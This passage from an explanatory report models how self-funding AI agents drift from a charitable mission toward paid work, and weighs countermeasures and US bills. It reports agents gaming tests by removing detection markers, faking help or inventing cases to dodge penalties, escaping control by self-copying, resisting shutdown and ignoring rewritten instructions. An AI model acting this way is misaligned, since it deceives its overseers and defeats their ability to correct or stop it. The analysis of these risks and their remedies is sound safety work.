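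Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activity in a particular direction. The shift affects the numbers the model writes, though not in a way people would recognize. When another copy of the model learns to predict those numbers, it acquires a similar shift, which also affects how it talks about animals. A different model represents concepts differently, so training it on the same numbers doesn't produce the same preference.

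This limits what a parent could pass on. An owner who trained a successor on a different base model would probably avoid the hidden effect, although *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that its experiments did not test transfer between models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, whose training method the company has not disclosed. A self-funding agent would have a financial reason to choose LoRA.

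Even with LoRA, the trait often depended on the prompt. In one setup, Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9 percent. A child agent with a new prompt might therefore show little of a hidden trait inherited from its parent.

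*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examines a situation closer to that of a working agent. Its students trained on filtered data from teachers that tended to take destructive actions. Unsafe behavior rose by 34.3 percentage points when the students used structured commands. In an environment where their tool calls took effect, it was 20.0 points higher than in a control group. The results varied greatly between training runs.

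Those students became more destructive when their instructions were ambiguous, but they largely obeyed explicit prohibitions. The successor of a revenue-seeking agent might similarly respect a fixed quota of free cases but favor paying clients wherever its instructions left a choice. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments tested a preference for paid work. Hidden traits matter only to owners who filter their training data. If an owner fine-tunes a successor on the parent's most profitable jobs, the successor learns the preference from examples that openly show it.

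### Copying winners and training them further

Engineers already combine learning and selection on purpose. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), by Jaderberg and colleagues, describes a method for training many neural networks at the same time with different settings. At intervals, a network that performs poorly copies the weights and settings of a better one, makes small random changes to the copied settings, and continues training. The method doesn't need a central process to coordinate the population.

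The copied weights contain what the better network has learned, so the network that receives them doesn't have to start again. An owner could do the same with a fleet of legal-help agents by replacing the lowest earners' weights with the highest earner's each month, then training every agent on its own sales. In the Price equation, the overwriting would count as selection and the further training as transmission.

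Frequent copying can favor quick gains over better long-term results. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the example of the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves a network's weights. A good hand-designed schedule often keeps this rate high for much of training before lowering it. Population-based training selects networks by their current performance, which can lead to worse performance at the end. Similarly, an owner who copied the month's best earner could overwrite an agent that was building a reputation among tenants and would have earned more the following year.

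How an owner measures success also affects how a lineage of agents develops. Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code and later generations keep the successful changes. One descendant got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool results by removing the markers the test used to detect them. Copying a high scorer like this would spread the trick as readily as a real improvement.

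### Whether learning and selection compound

In Lo and Zhao's model, learning and selection both bring a population closer to the mix of work that the market rewards. The remaining gap in generation $t$ is

$$\bar f_t - p_{\text{new}} = (1-q_t)(f_t-p_{\text{new}})$$

Here $\bar f_t$ is the average probability of taking a paid job, $p_{\text{new}}$ is the best probability, and $q_t$ is the share of agents that suited the new market from the start. The other agents take paid jobs with probability $f_t$. Selection reduces their share, $1-q_t$, and learning reduces the gap between their probability and the best one, $f_t-p_{\text{new}}$.

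The two rates of improvement do not add together, even though the gap is a product, because learning removes the differences that selection depends on. The suited lineage grows faster only while the others match the market less well, and its growth advantage is roughly proportional to the square of their distance from the best mix. When learning halves that distance, the advantage falls to about a quarter.

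The table shows the consequences in Lo and Zhao's example, where the best probability changes from 0.40 to 0.60. The last column gives the total rise in the suited lineage's odds in a typical run, however long the run lasts.

| Gap closed by learning per generation, $\lambda$ | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Total rise in the suited lineage's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selection alone) | 0.162 | No limit |
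| 0.02 | 0.040 | 7.7 times |
| 0.05 | 0.103 | 2.3 times |
| 0.10 | 0.211 | 1.5 times |

With $\lambda = 0.05$, a suited lineage that starts with one agent in 10,000 typically grows to only about 2.3 in 10,000. By the time it could have become common, the other agents have learned to do the same work. The long-run rate of 0.103 comes entirely from learning, and it is lower than the 0.162 that selection alone produces.

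This lower rate matters little when suited agents are rare, because selection alone is so slow at the start. Based on average growth rates, a population without learning would need about 309 generations to catch up with one whose $\lambda$ is 0.05. By then, about a ten-millionth of the original gap would remain in each population.

Combining selection and learning helps more when suited agents are already common. If they make up half the population, selection and learning with $\lambda = 0.05$ together cut regret to 1 percent in roughly 30 to 35 generations, compared with 40 for selection alone and 46 for learning alone. If learning did not weaken selection, the combination would take about 20 generations.

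This assumes that the unsuited agents all learn the same thing at the same speed. If they learn unevenly, selection can act on the resulting differences. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1 percent chance per month of discovering a profitable new service. If they cannot copy one another, about half will have discovered it after 69 months. If successful agents pass the discovery to their copies, and the ratio of agents with it to agents without it doubles each month, one of the 100 will probably find the service within two months, and its lineage can reach half the population about seven months later.

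Copying speeds up revenue-seeking most when profitable discoveries are rare, copies inherit them, and other agents are slow to catch up. Copying adds little if every agent can read the same price list and reach the same conclusion.

Learning and selection can also substitute for each other. Brennan and colleagues show that selection among agents that never change can produce exactly the same average behavior as one kind of learning. Suppose a learning agent starts by taking paid jobs half the time and counts each result. After one success with paid work, it takes paid jobs two thirds of the time, and after a second success, three quarters of the time.

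Average behavior can also change in a large population whose members never learn. If their fixed probabilities of taking paid work are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average starts at one half, as it did for the learner. When only paid work succeeds, agents that favor it leave more copies, so the average rises to two thirds after one generation and three quarters after two. Because these averages match the learner's, an investigator would need records of individual agents and their parents to tell selection from learning.

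### When training and the market pull in different directions

Training can also oppose selection. Lo and Zhao consider an evaluator that steers agents towards one mix of work while the market rewards another. They prove that the agents approach the evaluator's target as quickly as they would approach a correct one, and that trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Any lineage that already suits the market grows faster than the others and eventually takes over.

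Lo and Zhao call this takeover a correction because they assume that the evaluator is wrong. But suppose a charity trains its agents to take paid jobs with a probability of 0.50, so that tenants receive the rest of their work, while the market favors 0.60. The charity chose 0.50 to serve its founding mission, so it could see the shift toward seeking revenue as a loss of that mission rather than a correction.

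The market-suited lineage has a growth advantage of $0.6\log 1.2 + 0.4\log 0.8$, or about 0.020 per generation. It would need about 457 generations to grow from 0.01 percent of the population to half, according to the takeover formula. The table shows the same calculation for other training targets.

| Probability of paid work at which training holds the agents | Growth advantage of the market-suited lineage | Generations from 0.01% to half |
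|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.382 | 24 |
| 0.40 | 0.081 | 114 |
| 0.50 | 0.020 | 457 |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 1,808 |
| 0.58 | 0.0008 | about 11,200 |

Training agents to do more free work than market selection favors preserves more of that work while the agents last, but other agents replace them sooner. If a charity trains its agents to do 80 percent free work, they fall to half the population in 24 generations. If it accepts 42 percent, they can remain in the majority for more than 11,000 generations.

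The takeover requires a lineage that the charity doesn't control, such as a competitor's agents or the descendants of a single fork that no longer receives the charity's training. If no such lineage exists or later arrives, nothing in Lo and Zhao's model can replace the trained agents, so they stay at the charity's target.

### Why copies bring the first violation forward

More copies give a lineage more opportunities to break a rule. In Brennan and colleagues' model of one agent, 1,000 lessons in proper conduct delay the likely first violation until the 37th lesson that rewards only completed tasks. A company that runs $M$ copies of that agent and checks each one's decision whenever the situation arises sees $M$ decisions each time instead of one.

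The probability of seeing no violation in $n$ rounds is then the single agent's probability multiplied by itself $M$ times, or about $e^{-Mn^2/(2n_H)}$, where $n_H$ is the number of lessons in conduct. This falls to one half at

$$n \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n_H\ln 2}{M}}$$

so $M$ copies shorten the median wait by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$. The factor is not $M$ because the copies are less likely to break the rule in early rounds, when they have had fewer task-only lessons. The next table gives the wait after 1,000 lessons in conduct.

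| Copies | Rounds until a violation is likely | Decisions checked by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 |
| 10 | 12 | 120 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

A typical copy, like a single agent, breaks the rule half of the time only after 1,000 task-only lessons. But with 100 copies, a company is likely to see a violation by the fourth round, when each copy still follows the rule more than 99 percent of the time. To restore the original wait of about 37 rounds, the company would have to give the agent 100 times as many lessons in conduct before copying it.

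The formula assumes that the number of copies stays fixed, that the agent has had many lessons in conduct, and that the copies decide independently even though they share a disposition. If identical copies always made the same choice in the same situation, 100 of them would be no more likely than one to produce a violation in a given round.

A shared memory would have the opposite effect. If ten copies handled different cases and each added one task-only lesson per round to a common file, they would accumulate lessons ten times as fast. A first violation would become likely by the fifth round instead of the twelfth, and the copies' usual conduct would reverse after 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

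## Which countermeasures work against which route

Some countermeasures control how experience changes a single agent, and others control which agents survive and leave copies. An agent with frozen weights and no memory cannot learn to turn tenants away, but it may still go bankrupt while agents that serve fewer tenants survive. Even if an agent cannot copy itself, its behavior can drift for as long as it runs.

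### Closing the channels inside one agent

Freezing the weights stops any change that comes through training. The owner loses little by this if the agent runs on a hosted model, which the agent ordinarily can't retrain anyway. Pilgrim and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 4.6 will keep the same underlying model for its lifetime. But the owner does give up any improvement that training could bring, including better legal help. Freezing the weights also doesn't stop the agent from writing "take paying clients first" in its notes.

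Restoring a checked version of the memory and instructions removes such notes. The owner should restart the agent at the same time, because some models in the simulated investment funds kept pursuing profit after researchers rewrote their instructions mid-run. Restoring also deletes any useful notes the agent has made since the last check, such as the state of each tenant's case. Storing case files separately from the agent's notes about which clients to prefer would reduce that loss.

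The model of learned conduct by Brennan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often to restore an agent to its original state. Suppose an agent has had 1,000 lessons in following a rule and then meets 100 situations that reward only completing the task. If the owner never restores it, it has a 99 percent chance of breaking the rule at least once. Restoring it after every ten situations lowers that chance to 42 percent. Restoring it after every situation still leaves a chance of about 10 percent, because the original agent already had a small chance of breaking the rule.

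An owner who keeps revenue out of the training reward can still train the agent for other qualities, but gives up whatever training on sales would have earned. Another measure in the reward may also act as a proxy for revenue. El and Zou rewarded sales pitches that simulated customers preferred, with no money involved, and misrepresentation still rose. A charity that scores its agents by client satisfaction runs a similar risk if mostly paying clients answer the survey.

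The training method also matters. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks to choose between completing a task and following a rule. Networks that learned to predict which action people would reward chose each action about as often as people rewarded it, as long as they kept practicing on their whole history. Networks that learned to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always choosing the action people rewarded more often. If a market rewarded paid work 60 percent of the time, an agent trained to repeat its own successes might stop taking tenants altogether.

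Continued training on proper conduct adds lessons that reward following the rule. In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent ends up taking each action in proportion to how often its lessons reward that action. If 19 lessons in 20 reward only the sale, the agent ends up breaking the rule 95 percent of the time, so an occasional refresher is not enough. To keep violations below 5 percent, trainers would need more than 19 lessons in conduct for every lesson that rewards only the sale. Their alternative is to keep task-only experience from changing the agent at all.

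Continued practice on old lessons also made a large difference in their networks. The researchers gave the networks about 139 lessons per situation from people, then moved them to a setting that rewarded only the task. Among networks that predicted rewards, those that kept practicing on their whole history broke the rule 12 percent of the time after 21 task-only lessons per situation, while those that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97 percent of the time after 3.5 such lessons per situation.

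A full history also keeps bad lessons. When the task-only setting came first, with about 14 lessons per situation, the networks with a full history still broke the rule about 10 percent of the time after 139 lessons from people. An owner who finds that an agent has drifted should therefore remove the bad examples before training it further.

### Prohibitions and learned conduct

A prohibition makes an action unavailable, whatever the agent has learned. Brennan and colleagues point out that an instruction to refuse counts as a prohibition only if the agent never takes the forbidden action. Ordinary software can come closer to that standard. If a scheduler reserves 30 slots a week for tenants and never offers them for sale, the agent can't choose to sell them. The scheduler must run where the agent can't edit it, so it can't be part of an Automaton's source code.

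A prohibition protects an agent against bad lessons but also blocks good ones. To compare a prohibition with learned conduct, Brennan and colleagues let an agent start as if it had already had a given number of lessons in following the rule. An unlimited number amounts to a prohibition. The table gives their results for 139 encounters with the same situation. The rule is always right in the middle two columns, while in the last column people want the agent to break it 5 percent of the time.

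| Lessons built in at the start | Expected violations per agent | Chance that 100 copies survive if one violation shuts them all down | Chance that 100 copies survive if the rule is sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.87 | Under 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The model removes every copy that makes the wrong choice, so a mistaken prohibition wipes out the population unless at least one copy breaks it. A real agent that wrongly refuses one job usually loses only the fee. When losses are this small, always following a rule can be the best policy even if the rule is occasionally wrong.

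Brennan and colleagues therefore advise deciding separately for each situation whether to use a prohibition. A prohibition suits forging a tenant's signature, but not the number of tenants to accept in a bad month, because the right number depends on the agent's reserves. The model includes only two actions, so it leaves out the easy third option of stopping to ask the owner.

### Whether money can buy a violation

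An agent can respect a rule only because nobody has yet offered it enough. Brennan and colleagues' payoff test, described earlier, can reveal this weakness because it varies only the value of the task. Suppose an agent weighs the value of the task, $u_T$, against the seriousness of the rule, $u_C$, with fixed weights $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$. In their model, it breaks the rule with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_T u_T-\theta_C u_C)}}$$

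Unless $\theta_T$ is zero, the probability that the agent breaks the rule approaches 1 as the task becomes more valuable. The agent breaks the rule more often than not once the task is worth more than $\theta_C u_C/\theta_T$. In Brennan and colleagues' example, the weights that best fit human judgments are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. For a rule with a seriousness of 2.5, the threshold is therefore 3.4. The agent breaks this rule 0.5 percent of the time when the task is worth 1, 29 percent when it is worth 3, and 99.6 percent when it is worth 6.

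Setting $\theta_T$ to zero removes that drawback, but the agent then completes the task at most half the time, even where people usually want it done. An agent that has learned only how often people reward each action avoids both problems.

The test should include offers larger than any the agent has seen. The researchers trained the neural networks on task values up to 3, then tested values up to 6 on a rule that people never wanted broken. Networks that learned to repeat their own rewarded actions always kept the rule within the training range, but at a value of 6 they broke it 69 or 83 percent of the time, depending on whether they had practiced on their full history. Networks that learned to predict rewards broke it 8 or 9 percent of the time. These are averages over five runs of very small networks, and nobody has run the language-model experiment that Brennan and colleagues propose.

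For the legal-help agent, an evaluator could offer $5, $50, $500 and $5,000 for a slot that a tenant needs, restoring the same saved state before each trial. How often the agent sells the slot matters as well as whether sales rise with the offer, because an agent that sells at every price also shows no rise. The test can't identify how the agent became willing to sell, but it is useful against both routes because it can detect that willingness whether it came from a founding prompt that always favored money or from a habit the agent learned last week.

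### Paying for the mission

Funding the mission separately can remove the reward for abandoning it, depending on the terms of the funding. The table shows how different terms would affect two of the earlier legal-help agents, one with 50 free cases a week and one with 10.

| Donor's support | Weekly result with 50 free cases | Weekly result with 10 free cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$100 | +$100 |
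| $100 a week to every agent | $0 | +$200 |
| $2 for each free case | $0 | +$120 |
| $5 for each free case | +$150 | +$150 |

The equal grant keeps the 50-case agent in business, but it also lets the 10-case agent save $1,000 for a copy in five weeks instead of ten. Paying $2 per free case, enough to cover the computing, also prevents the bankruptcy, but the 10-case lineage still spreads because only it makes a profit.

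Only the $5 payment makes both agents equally profitable. It replaces the fee that the agent gave up, so market selection no longer favors paid work, and an agent that learns from its balance has no reason to prefer paid cases. The donor pays $250 a week for an agent that handles 50 free cases a week, and now has to worry that an agent will invent tenants to collect the money.

### Support for helpful lineages

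Helping people doesn't by itself give a lineage an advantage, as Lo and Zhao show in their November 2026 draft on the coexistence of humans and AI. If an agent helps tenants keep their homes and they later buy contract reviews, they may buy them from any agent, including one that never served a tenant. Unhelpful lineages can therefore benefit without spending resources on help.

Support can favor helpful lineages if people direct it towards them. In Lo and Zhao's model, helping uses up a fraction $c$ of what an agent could spend on copies. In each generation, a shock such as a failure of shared servers hits every agent at once with probability $p$. After a shock, an agent leaves $h_A$ copies from its own resources and $h_H$ more if people rescue it. People rescue a helpful agent with probability $s$ and an unhelpful one with probability $1-s$.

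Helping then works like insurance, because it slows growth in ordinary times but improves survival after a shock. If $s$ is above one half and people provide nothing except rescue, the lineage that grows fastest helps with probability

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\frac{1-s}{2s-1}-(1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

where a negative result counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the rescues that go to unhelpful agents by mistake, and the third subtracts the agent's ability to recover alone. The table gives the result when shocks occur in 2 percent of generations and helping costs 10 percent.

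| Accuracy of rescue, $s$ | Agent's own recovery relative to human rescue, $h_A/h_H$ | Share of helpful actions that selection favors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

Rescue alone therefore supports little helping when shocks are rare, even if people never make a mistake. Rewards in ordinary times can support more. If a reward adds a fraction $B$ to an agent's normal growth, selection favors agents that always help once $(2s-1)B \geq c$. With a cost of 10 percent, a donor who judges agents correctly 90 percent of the time must give a reward of 12.5 percent. At 75 percent accuracy, the reward must be 20 percent, and at 55 percent it must be as large as the agent's normal growth.

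Offering rescue is a weak way to control self-funding agents, because an agent that can recover alone has less reason to earn rescue. Lo and Zhao also let lineages invest in their own recovery. Once that investment gives more protection than the same amount of resources put into helping, selection switches abruptly from helping to investment. Population growth can also weaken the incentive, because a rescue fund of fixed size provides less for each agent.

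Donors may also stop checking which agents help. Checking costs money, and in the model, if everyone shares the benefits equally, those who skip it do better than those who pay for it. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

### Penalties and the end of control

A charity could penalize unhelpful agents instead, for example by restricting their copying. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of agent under such a penalty. One helps people, another ignores them, a third only pretends to help, and a fourth copies itself where nobody can penalize it. Evaluators misjudge the first two 10 percent of the time and never catch the other two. Helping reduces an agent's growth by 10 percent, pretending to help by 15 percent and escaping by 20 percent. The table gives each agent's growth relative to an agent with no such reductions or penalties.

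| Reduction in growth for agents judged unhelpful | Ignores people | Helps | Appears helpful | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Selection favors real help only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. With a weaker penalty, ignoring people is still more profitable. A stronger one hurts honest agents so much when evaluators misjudge them that pretending to help becomes the better strategy. A legal-help agent, for example, might file made-up tenant cases.

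More accurate evaluation helps more than harsher penalties. If the error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, any penalty above about 11 percent favors real help, with no upper limit. But if pretending costs less than helping, no penalty works, and the charity would have to make fraud harder, perhaps by contacting a random sample of tenants.

Helpful conduct can also disappear once the penalties end. Suppose helping costs 5 percent and people no longer treat helpful agents any better. In each generation without shocks, a lineage that always helps loses 5 percent relative to one that never does. The ratio of the first to the second halves about every 14 generations and falls to about 8 percent of its original value after 50. If unhelpful agents were very rare when the penalties ended, most agents could still be helpful after 50 generations, and the charity might wrongly conclude that it no longer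 needed the controls.

Rewards for helpful agents should therefore start before controls end. Lo and Zhao show that if the rewards start later, helpful lineages must first recover from their decline during the gap, and selection can't bring back any that have died out.

### Limits on copying and the choice of parents

Copying limits don't stop selection through bankruptcy. If none of the ten unchanging legal-help agents may copy itself, the five that take 50 free cases a week still go bankrupt, and the average per agent falls from 30 to 10 as before. The only difference is that five agents remain at the end instead of ten, so tenants get 50 free cases a week in total instead of 100.

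A limit on the rate of copying is more useful when every lineage is profitable. In an earlier example, a lineage that kept its whole surplus grew by 10 percent a week, and one that gave a fifth to its mission grew by 8 percent. If the limit holds both to 5 percent, the first no longer outgrows the second. It still builds up larger reserves, and these could determine which lineage survives a bad year.

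Approval of parents acts at the point where a preference learned by one agent could start to spread through selection. A reviewer can examine a profitable agent before it makes a copy, and can require the copy to start from the checked original instead of the parent's memory. When one of ten legal-help agents had learned to prefer paid work, the average after 40 weeks was 28.6 free cases if its copies started from the original, compared with 17.2 if they started from its memory. Approval doesn't correct the parent, which still takes only 10 free cases.

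Reviewers will make mistakes. If the changed lineage can afford to double every ten weeks but a reviewer blocks nine copies in ten, it grows by 10 percent every ten weeks and takes about 73 weeks to double. Each mistaken approval also lets through a parent whose drift the reviewer couldn't see, and if copies inherit that drift, later reviews become harder. Reviewers would be harder to fool if they used the payoff test, or checked how many tenants the parent has actually served, than if they read its instructions.

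Other countermeasures depend on lineage records, although the records themselves don't change any agent's conduct or chances of survival. They let an owner apply the Price equation and recall every descendant of a parent later found to have drifted. Without them, a limit on the number of copies per lineage would be almost impossible to enforce.

### Identity, ownership and liability in law

Several American proposals would make agents easier to trace. One is the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop ways to find agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 3 September 2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed the bill as not yet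 formally introduced on 16 September, but IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two representatives had introduced it. The standards IANS describes are for agents inside government and corporate networks, so they might not cover an agent on a server it rents for itself.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. He also wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. The effect on a legal-help agent would depend largely on whether that duty covered tenants or only paying customers.

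Delaware is considering whether to let an AI agent have its own company. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a supervised trial in which the company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, and would not need to have profit as its purpose. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* adds that the agent would have to keep a log of its activities, and that a person or organization would have to give the company enough capital. That backer would not be liable for the company's debts unless it failed to provide the capital or used the company for crime or fraud. State lawmakers are expected to consider the draft proposal in January 2027.

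The capital requirement matters because a company can't pay more than it owns. In the earlier example, breaking the law lost money because each violation gained $100 but one in 50 led to a $10,000 fine, an average loss of $200 per violation. An agent with only $1,000 loses at most $20 per violation on average, so it gains $80. It would need at least $5,000 of capital at risk before violations stopped being profitable. Without a capital requirement, selection could favor lineages of poor agents that break the law and occasionally go bankrupt.

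Other proposals would make people liable for harm that agents cause. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers hacking, after a hearing on 30 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that it would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, and to developers who fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking they had reason to expect. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law, argues that developers should not escape responsibility for injuries merely because an agent caused them in a new or obscure way.

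Liability can discourage fraud and hacking whether revenue-seeking arises through learning or market selection, provided the cost reaches whoever trains, copies or funds the agent. It does little to keep an agent on its founding mission. For example, a legal-help agent that turns tenants away to serve paying clients may be breaking its creator's instructions without breaking any law.

Requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI systems is not enough if agents can copy themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require companies with advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend them, according to WLRN. Semafor notes that a model could resist by copying itself across the internet. If a self-funding agent has already paid another provider to host a copy, switching off the original leaves the copy running. Both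 sides of the PNAS exchange supported a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but this is only a recommendation by researchers.

If one owner restricts its agents, a rival's unrestricted lineage may displace them. No single owner can solve this problem, but rules that bind every competitor address it. A rule that covers 99 percent of agents can still fail, even if everyone it covers obeys, because a lineage that makes up the exempt 1 percent and has a growth advantage of 0.10 could grow to half the population in about 46 generations.

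The broadest federal proposals focus on companies that build models. The Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026, would require audits of AI developers. Anthropic's draft would require developers of the most powerful models to test them and submit them to independent evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and, as MeriTalk reports, have the United States seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building it. Someone running a self-funding agent on an existing model might have no duties under any of these proposals.

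Congress had passed none of them by 16 October 2026 and was out of session until after the November elections. The Straits Times reported that Congress had not yet passed any federal AI law. A selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists one narrower exception, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with deepfakes.

### Measures that reach both routes

The next table sets each measure against the two routes. It assumes that the measure works as intended.

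| Measure | Within-agent learning | Market selection | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing weights | Stops changes through training only | Continues, and may matter more | No improvement through training |
| Restoring checked memory and instructions | Removes what the agent wrote | Continues among agents with different originals | Loses useful notes |
| Keeping revenue out of the training reward | Removes one push towards revenue | Continues | Customer approval may act as a substitute |
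| Continued training on conduct | Offsets contrary lessons | Continues, and works against conduct that costs money | People must keep judging the agent |
| Hard prohibition | Blocks one action | Favors rivals without the rule if it costs money | Can't adapt if the rule is wrong |
| Equal grants to all agents | Leaves paid work more profitable | Prevents bankruptcies but speeds up profitable copies | Money goes to unhelpful agents too |
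| Full payment for mission work | Removes the financial reason to drift | Removes the advantage of paid work | Expensive, and invites false claims |
| Penalties for unhelpful agents | Can teach real help or pretense | Can favor real help or pretense | Depends on accurate evaluation |
| Limit on copying | No direct effect | Slows growth but not bankruptcy | Lasting agents can keep drifting |
| Approval of parents | Keeps detected drift out of copies | Slows the spread of changed lineages | Hidden drift gets through |
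| Lineage records and registration | Help to detect drift | Help to detect selection | No effect without enforcement |
| Liability | Discourages illegal conduct | Removes or weakens lawbreakers | Doesn't protect a mission that the law ignores |
| Rules for all competitors | Depends on the rule | Remove the advantage of exempt rivals | Hard to enforce everywhere |

Full payment for mission work is the only measure in the table that removes the cause of both routes, because it stops paid work from being more profitable than mission work. Liability also works against both routes, but only for illegal conduct. Parent approval works against the learning route only once an agent tries to copy itself.

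Freezing agents can increase the effect of selection, because learning no longer removes the differences that selection depends on. But it can still delay the change. In Lo and Zhao's example of a market that shifts towards paid work, selection alone takes an average of 145 generations to complete most of the change, compared with 46 for learning that closes 5 percent of the gap per generation.

A copying limit can make agents more likely to break a rule if it concentrates work in a few long-lived agents. Suppose ten agents have each had 100 lessons in following a rule, and 1,000 task-only jobs arrive. In Brennan and colleagues' model, sharing the jobs equally raises each agent's probability of breaking the rule to 50 percent. If a copying limit leaves one agent to do all 1,000 jobs, its probability reaches 91 percent. An owner who limits copying should therefore restore the remaining agents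 more often.

An owner can guard against both routes by combining measures. A charity could restore every agent to its checked version each week and replace any that goes bankrupt with a copy of the same original, while allowing no other copies. In the example of ten unchanging agents, replacing the five that fail costs $5,000 every ten weeks. The other five earn a surplus of $5,000 over the same period, so the charity can pay for the replacements if it controls all the wallets. Tenants keep their 300 free cases a week, but the agents that serve most of these tenants no longer fund themselves.
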